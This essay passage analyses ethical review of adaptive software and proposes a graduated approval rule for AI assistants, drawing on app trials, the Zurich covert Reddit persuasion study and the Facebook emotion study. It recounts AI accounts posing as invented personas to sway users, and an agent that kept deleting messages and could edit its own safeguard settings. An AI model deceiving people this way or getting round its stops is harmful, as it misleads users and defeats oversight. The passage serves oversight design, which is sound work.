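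Some problems only became clear afterwards. An engineering error made the data from seven of the 79 participants unusable. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) leaves out ten participants because synchronisation faults caused them to receive messages outside their 70 days. The software therefore exceeded a limit on what the trial would do to people, although a few stray messages about toothbrushing do little damage.

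Gullapalli and colleagues also found that many prompts came too late to be useful. Participants gave their usual brushing times when they joined, and the app scheduled prompts by those times throughout the trial. The algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt, but not when to send it. On 47.6 percent of the 1,808 occasions when a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first. Nothing flagged the problem, because the system was following the protocol.

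The team corrected this in a new, separately registered trial, in which the timing adapts to each person. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing on 58.8 percent of occasions, compared with 48.8 percent for the times they had supplied themselves. Because the rule in the original trial was fixed in advance, its participants got badly timed prompts to the end. That seems acceptable for a low-risk app, since fixing the rule made it clear what was tested, but it would be much harder to defend if a mistimed action could hurt someone.

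MiWaves was a sister trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that staff removed several participants on the first day because they had joined fraudulently, but the algorithm's list of participants was not updated. As a result, one participant received the decision meant for another. Engineers fixed the fault within a day. A participant who exercised the right to withdraw could have triggered the same fault, so the software has to provide for withdrawal as well as the consent form.

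The trial's own staff and engineers did all this monitoring, which checked whether the system worked as designed. Trella and colleagues present it as an addition to independent safety boards. A board can ask, for example, whether nine prompts a week is too many, even if the system sent them as intended.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich also had a plan, an ethics review and human checks, but their subjects did not know about the experiment. The subjects were users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, AI accounts posing as ordinary users posted 1,783 comments there, according to The Decoder. The accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly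 Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In one, the model received only the post. In another, it imitated comments that had previously changed people's minds on the forum. In the third, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their posting history. The instructions to that second model, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed, falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent".

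The researchers wrote that the ethics committee had approved the study, but the university's account is more qualified. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the committee had reviewed a project in 2024 on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", and that one of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

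The committee's opinion was not binding. Swiss law requires formal approval for research on disease and on the workings of the human body, which probably explains why a study of persuasion needed only an advisory opinion. The researchers told nobody about the experiment while it was running, and they acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

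Whether the design changed after the review is disputed. The forum's moderators alleged that the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to arguments personalised to each user without consulting it again. The committee's description of the project is consistent with that allegation, but the statement the university gave 404 Media does not confirm or refute it. It is also unclear how much personal information the model used. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* notes that the researchers described only broad categories such as age, while their registered plan was for the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

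Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal, and told the moderators that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The committee announced stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was sending the university formal legal demands. The canton's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling of users might have broken the law.

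The term "minimal risk" leaves out the harm to the forum, which depends on people believing that a stranger's story is true, though it may fairly describe what one comment does to one reader. Sara Gilbert, who directs research on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Reading each comment for harmful content could not detect the harm to the forum, because that harm came from who appeared to be writing.

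The defence that disclosure would have ruined the study is also weaker than it sounds. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. That method cannot show whether a real poster changes their mind, but researchers can do what psychologists routinely do and recruit people who agree in advance that they may be misled about some details. These volunteers might be more suspicious than ordinary users, which would make the results somewhat less realistic, but medical researchers also accept less realistic results in order to get consent.

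### When testing a product counts as research

If Reddit itself had run a similar test to improve its service, it probably wouldn't have needed an ethics committee. In the best-known example, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for one week in January 2012, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

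The effect was tiny, but the article caused an uproar because nobody had asked the users for permission. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Journalists then found that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the study because Facebook had run it and the Cornell researchers saw only the results. The journal published a statement of concern about the lack of consent, but noted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules.

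Those rules, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and they apply mainly to studies that a federal agency runs or pays for. Oralytics therefore needed approval. A company testing two versions of its own feed is not covered, because it pays for the test itself and wants to know only which version works better for its product. Food and Drug Administration rules bind private companies only when they test drugs, medical devices and similar products. Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state, and two law professors there argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken that law.

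Whether an experiment on users needs ethical review depends on its purpose and funding, and hardly at all on its risk. A review board assessed an app that nudges people to brush their teeth, yet the behaviour of a general chatbot that discusses suicide with its users can change overnight without such a review. Academics are not always stricter when the data are already public. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 count in which only 13.9 percent of studies using Reddit data mentioned a review board or something similar.

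European law has no single equivalent of the Common Rule. Companies testing medicines or medical devices on people need an ethics committee's review and the participants' consent, and medical software can count as a device. For other products, the General Data Protection Regulation matters more. It requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, whether in an experiment or in ordinary business, and sets stricter conditions for data about health or political opinions. The regulation counts privately funded work as scientific research too, but that classification mainly relaxes some limits on reusing data and does not trigger an ethics review.

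Two newer EU laws come closer to reviewing products by their risk. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms have to assess serious risks to the public before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on real people before they go on the market. A developer needs an approved testing plan and the informed consent of participants, who can withdraw without giving a reason. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions closely resemble those of a clinical trial, and the last is stricter, since nobody can reverse a dose of chemotherapy. But an assistant that handles one person's email and calendar would not usually count as high-risk, so its developer could test it without meeting these conditions.

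### The case against reviewing every adaptive product

Extending medical review to all software that learns from its users would overwhelm the committees. Oralytics had 11,060 occasions to decide on a prompt (140 for each of 79 participants), and a popular assistant makes more decisions than that every minute. Most of these decisions matter little. If a company had to wait weeks for permission to compare two button colours, it would stop running such tests.

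The legal scholar Michelle Meyer has made a subtler objection, that review aimed at experiments discourages companies from finding out whether their products do harm. A company can give everyone a new feature without asking anybody, but if it gives the feature to half its users and compares the results, critics accuse it of experimenting on people. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion, after the usual name for such comparisons, A/B tests. In 2019 she and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, many of whom objected to testing two policies against each other even when people did not object to imposing either one on everybody. One example was a hospital deciding whether to print safety checklists on posters or on doctors' badges.

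If OpenAI had released its flattering version of GPT-4o more slowly, with a comparison group and a proper measure of sycophancy, it would have learned more and exposed fewer people. This is a strong argument against using the presence of a comparison to decide whether a release needs ethical review.

Meyer's argument works best when both options are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. The Zurich study was not such a case, because people would have objected just as much if a bot posing as a rape survivor had replied to everyone. The argument also fits poorly with software that explores by itself. A hospital has looked at both the posters and the badges before it compares them, but an assistant may try an action that nobody has considered, on a user whose circumstances make it harmful.

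Bird and colleagues argued in 2016 that experimenting on users at scale is nothing new, but that systems which run the experiments themselves raise unanswered ethical questions. They consider these questions urgent because such systems could soon affect services such as transport and healthcare. Consent is an obvious difficulty. A person can agree to receive one of two known treatments, but it is less clear what they are agreeing to when the software will choose the treatments later.

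Oralytics suggests a partial answer, which is to review the learning rule and the list of permitted actions once instead of reviewing every decision. One approval covered all 11,060 occasions on which the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt. This was manageable because the algorithm had only those two options and the worst likely outcome was irritation. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank account has too many possible actions for a reviewer to inspect this way. The company would first have to restrict what the assistant may try, and the review would be only as good as those restrictions.

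Another proposal is lighter review inside companies. The law professor Ryan Calo suggested "consumer subject review boards" in 2013. After the uproar over its emotion study, Facebook set up an internal process in which managers pass sensitive projects to a wider group of staff. People who know the product can decide quickly and send only the risky cases for closer scrutiny. But they work for the company that wants to launch the product, as the members of the Rennes safety committee worked for the companies running the trial.

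## An overdose limit for an assistant, worked through

To approve a learning rule once, as the board did for Oralytics, a reviewer needs one specific enough to check. The following rule is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It borrows the 25 percent cap from escalation with overdose control and applies it to an assistant with four levels of action:

1. Suggest: the assistant proposes paying a bill or declining an invitation.
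2. Draft for approval: it prepares the payment or the reply, and the user decides whether it goes out.
3. Act reversibly: it archives a message or moves a calendar entry, which the user can put back.
4. Act irreversibly: it sends the reply or the money.

The assistant may always make suggestions. It may use a higher level without supervision only when there is at most a 25 percent posterior probability that the harm rate at that level exceeds a set limit. Until then, each use of that level is a supervised trial, in which the user sees the action before it takes effect and judges the result. A trial counts as harmful if the user refuses the action, corrects it or later regrets it.

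The user chooses the overdose limits, which in this example are one third for drafts (a bad draft wastes a minute), 5 percent for reversible actions, and 1 percent for irreversible ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the reason for tightening them: a person who reviews each output catches some of the errors, but an agent acting alone has no such check.

### Counting harmless trials

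The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every harm rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the true rate is *h*, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The probability that *h* exceeds the limit is the area under this curve above the limit, divided by the whole area:

[(1 − limit)^(*n*+1) / (*n* + 1)] ÷ [1 / (*n* + 1)] = (1 − limit)^(*n*+1).

With a limit of 5 percent, 26 harmless trials give 0.95^27 = 0.2503, which just fails. One more gives 0.95^28 = 0.238, which passes. If one of the *n* trials did harm, the probability is instead

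(1 − limit)^(*n*+1) + (*n* + 1) × limit × (1 − limit)^*n*,

and the assistant needs about twice as many trials.

| Level | Limit on the harm rate | Trials needed with no harm | Trials needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for approval | One third | 3 | 7 |
| Act reversibly | 5% | 27 | 52 |
| Act irreversibly | 1% | 137 | 268 |

These counts are lenient. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the "rule of three": if none of *n* patients has a complication, a surgeon can be 95 percent confident that the complication rate is at most about 3/*n*. After 27 harmless trials, that bound is 11 percent, more than twice the limit.

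The closest published rule demands more. Weber and Taneja's promotion ladder required a low correction rate without fixing a number, but in a later paper the same pair derive one. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, solve (1 − limit)^*N* = 0.05, which gives 59 clean runs for a limit of 5 percent. They object to the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, since ten cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9 percent. (Their company sells software that applies such thresholds.)

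Most users probably decide by feel. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and in over 40 percent by their 750th session. Many experienced users are still watching, since they interrupt it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users.

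### Missed harms and borrowed evidence

The count of 27 assumes that the user notices every harm. If they notice only half, a true harm rate of 5 percent looks like 2.5 percent. The assistant then needs 0.975^(*n*+1) to be at most 0.25, which takes 54 trials. If the user notices one harm in ten, it takes 276.

Nobody knows the right fraction for a given user, and it probably falls as the trials go on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The later trials, which take the count past the threshold, may therefore be the least reliable.

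Careful checks of a random sample would help, but they would require many sessions. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, used a cheap, imperfect judge to label most test sessions and corrected for its mistakes with reliable labels for some of them. In their experiment with coding agents, this cut the number of reliable labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. (An AI model supplied the labels that counted as reliable, where a real developer might use people.) A developer may have thousands of recorded sessions, far more than a single user has.

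Evidence from earlier users shortens the process. Suppose it justifies a Beta(1,19) prior, which has an average harm rate of 5 percent and is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 18 harmless trials. After *n* harmless trials with a new user, the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.95^(19+*n*), so the assistant needs 9 such trials instead of 27.

This shortcut is riskier for an unusual user. If the assistant's true harm rate for someone is 20 percent, it still has a 13 percent chance (0.8^9) of completing 9 trials in a row without harm and gaining free use. If 27 trials are required, the chance falls to 0.2 percent.

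Whether that is acceptable depends on how common these users are. The Beta(1,19) prior implies that only 1.4 percent of users have a harm rate above 20 percent, but a company that knows only the average could be badly wrong about this. Suppose the assistant harms a quarter of users 20 percent of the time and never harms the rest. The average is still 5 percent. Even if the company knew this distribution and used it as the prior, the cap would allow free use from the first action, because the probability that a new user's rate exceeds 5 percent is exactly 25 percent.

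Ignoring the earlier users still requires choosing a prior, and that choice can affect the result. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice, and they recommend using all the available information. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative to the uniform one, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent. With the Jeffreys prior, 13 harmless trials are enough to meet the 5 percent limit.

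### Starting low and climbing one level at a time

Starting low requires a first action that is safe but still informative. TeGenero had to guess a safe first dose, and guessed wrong. The zero dose in Dragazis and Pacchiano's method is always safe, but nobody learns anything from it. An assistant has a better option, because it can make a suggestion without sending or deleting anything and still learn from the user's answer. Making suggestions is not quite harmless, since the assistant has to read a message before it can suggest a reply.

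*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which AI agents help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can read files and edit the user's working directories without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else or submit any job. Before relaxing the approval requirement for an action, the developers want evidence that the agents perform it reliably without human correction.

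The rule against skipping levels is easy for software to follow, but it protects the user only if each level is riskier than the one below. Often it isn't, partly because an action's risk doesn't depend only on whether it can be undone. The assistant can move a meeting back to its old time, but a colleague may already have cancelled their train. Sending a thank-you note is irreversible but nearly harmless.

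An action's level can also depend on the software around it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, concludes that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on the model. For example, a user can take back an email after sending it only if the app delays delivery, say by a minute.

A separate ladder for each class of action would remove much of this difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one class at a time, without letting a good record in one class count towards another. Taneja and Weber sort actions into 33 classes.

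But each ladder needs its own trials, so an assistant with 20 kinds of reversible action would need 540 harmless trials to use them all freely. Even if the true harm rate were 10 percent for all 20, twice the limit, about one would by luck complete its first 27 trials without harm. Combining similar actions saves trials but can hide a harmful one, just as combining cancer types hid the overdosed kidney patients.

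### Coherence and the probability cap

As long as the prior and the cap stay fixed, the rule needs no extra condition to be coherent, because a harm always raises the estimated probability that the rate is too high. If the 28th reversible action does harm, that probability rises from 24 to 57 percent. The assistant then goes back to supervised trials and needs 24 more without harm to reach the total of 52.

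A first harm has less effect after a long clean record. If it comes after 100 harmless actions, the probability rises only to about 3 percent, and the rule does not restrict the assistant. That is reasonable if the assistant misfiled a message, but not if it shared a confidential message with the wrong person. The rule counts each of these as one harm, so it needs a separate provision for severity.

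Published designs for agents make it easier to lose autonomy than to gain it. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a person must authorise every increase in an agent's autonomy, but no one has to authorise a reduction. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended, and automatically demotes an agent when its results fall below the required standard. An assistant could easily follow both practices, provided it learns of the harm.

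The probability cap is harder to transfer, because it is only valid if the trials resemble later use. An assistant that archives the same weekly newsletter 27 times has learned little about archiving anything else. Taneja and Weber treat their own thresholds as minimums for this reason. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and the record then describes a different system. And if using the assistant has changed what the user wants, the early trials measured wishes the user no longer has.

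If a reviewer stops every bad action, a clean record is evidence that the reviewer is careful but only weak evidence about the agent. Taneja and Weber concede that their ledger measures the failure rate under review, that the user needs to know the rate without review, and that they know of no way to work out the second rate from the ledger alone. The illustrative rule narrows this gap by counting refusals and corrections as harms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after fixing it. The approval rate is 100 percent, yet the agent would repeat the same error if it worked alone. No counting rule helps when the reviewer approves a bad action without reading it.

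Checking the record after every trial also weakens the cap. An assistant with a true harm rate of exactly 5 percent has a 25 percent chance of passing at the 27th trial. If it fails there, it can still pass at the 52nd, which brings the total chance to 35 percent, and later trials raise it further. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for a related quantity, the chance that the next test reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Their upper bound holds with the stated confidence however often the developer checks it.

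Even a valid cap limits the risk of only one action at a time. After 27 harmless trials, the chance under the model that the next action does harm is 3.4 percent, but the chance of at least one harm in the next 100 actions is 78 percent. A user who wants a limit for the whole year has to set that limit first and derive the cap for each action from it, just as the 5 percent allowed in SafeOpt covers an entire search.

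Risk grows faster still when an assistant can build up to a harm in stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four steps to complete a dangerous task and has failed all ten tests of each step. If every later failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5 percent confident from this record that its chance of completing the task stays within 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. An assistant's mistakes often persist. For example, a file it copied to a shared folder in March is still there in June, when it invites a guest to the folder.

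### Delayed harm, sentinel users and stopping

Waiting for delayed harm requires some idea of how long the harm takes to appear. An assistant that archives ten messages a day could complete 27 trials in three days, before the user misses any of the messages. It should therefore count a trial only after its observation period ends, which software can track. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a late outcome must stay linked to the decision that caused it, or the system will count failures discovered after the review period as successes.

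The right period varies by action. Someone may notice a payment to the wrong account within days, but a cancelled insurance policy may cause no trouble until there is a fire. Long periods and infrequent actions make the rule impractical. An assistant that pays the rent once a month would need more than two years for 27 trials, and over eleven years for the 137 that the irreversible level requires. Taneja and Weber suggest using such numbers as a guide to which actions nobody can responsibly automate.

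Sentinel users can protect others from faults that affect many people in the same way. A company could release an update to 300 volunteers first. If a bug that sends every message twice affects one user in a hundred, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 300 will have it. Sentinel users offer little protection against harm that depends on a person's own wishes, because a volunteer who is glad that the assistant declined a family invitation tells the company almost nothing about how the next user would feel. Volunteers also take a risk for the benefit of others, so they should agree to it and know how to withdraw.

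If a harm is specific to one person, testing on other people won't reveal it, so that person has to be their own sentinel. The assistant can reduce the risk by first trying a new kind of action where a mistake would do little harm, for example on a reminder to the user before a message to their employer.

Stopping rules suit software better than medicine in one respect, because a user can cut off an assistant's access in seconds, while a doctor cannot remove a drug that a patient has already absorbed. The rule must list in advance which harms trigger a stop, and one serious harm should be enough. The Rennes protocol's threshold of four would make no sense for a single user.

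The stop must also work when the assistant does not cooperate, as when the agent in Yan's account kept deleting messages. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent that can run commands on the user's computer could edit the settings that install their safeguard. A reliable stop should therefore be somewhere the assistant cannot change it, such as with the bank or the email provider, which can refuse the assistant's requests.

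### Harm too rare to test for

The rule fails when the harm is both rare and catastrophic, such as emptying a savings account. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 13,862 harmless trials, or almost four years at ten a day. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be a 75 percent chance of at least one catastrophe during those trials. That chance is about the same for any limit, because the rule requires a run of harmless trials that an assistant right at the limit would complete only a quarter of the time. That risk is tolerable when the harm is a misfiled message.

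Shorter tests will usually miss a rare failure. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calculates that 50 trials have a 95 percent chance of missing a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. When they miss it, the result is the same as for a system that never fails.

Self-driving cars show how much evidence it takes to establish that a harm is rare. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that test-driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a RAND figure that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's driverless taxis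 have covered 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo could collect this evidence because it pools records from its whole fleet, and because injuries are much more common than deaths. The pooled record still covers limited conditions, since the cars keep to mapped city streets (Quartz, 2026). A company could pool its users' records in the same way to look for software faults. But an assistant's rarest harms may depend on one person's circumstances, and that person's record will never be long enough to reveal them.

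More data would not solve the problem entirely. Li and colleagues point out that if an event too unlikely to detect can do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures. A user can instead limit the damage, which doesn't require estimating a probability. If a bank refuses any payment above £50 from the assistant and also limits the number of payments, a possible catastrophe becomes a small loss. A one-day delay on deletions makes them reversible, as long as somebody checks within the day.

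Some actions should stay under human approval however good the record is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what an organisation allows it to do, and a clean record is mainly evidence of ability. Taneja and Weber write that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable", so in their system an agent can never earn free use of 13 of the 33 action classes, including deploying software, running destructive commands and accessing passwords.

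This need not burden the user much. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions its models took for business customers and developers were irreversible. The estimate relies on classifications by Anthropic's own model. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, so the share may be higher for an assistant that mostly sends email. The user is more likely to read each request for approval if there are few requests and most concern actions that cannot be undone.
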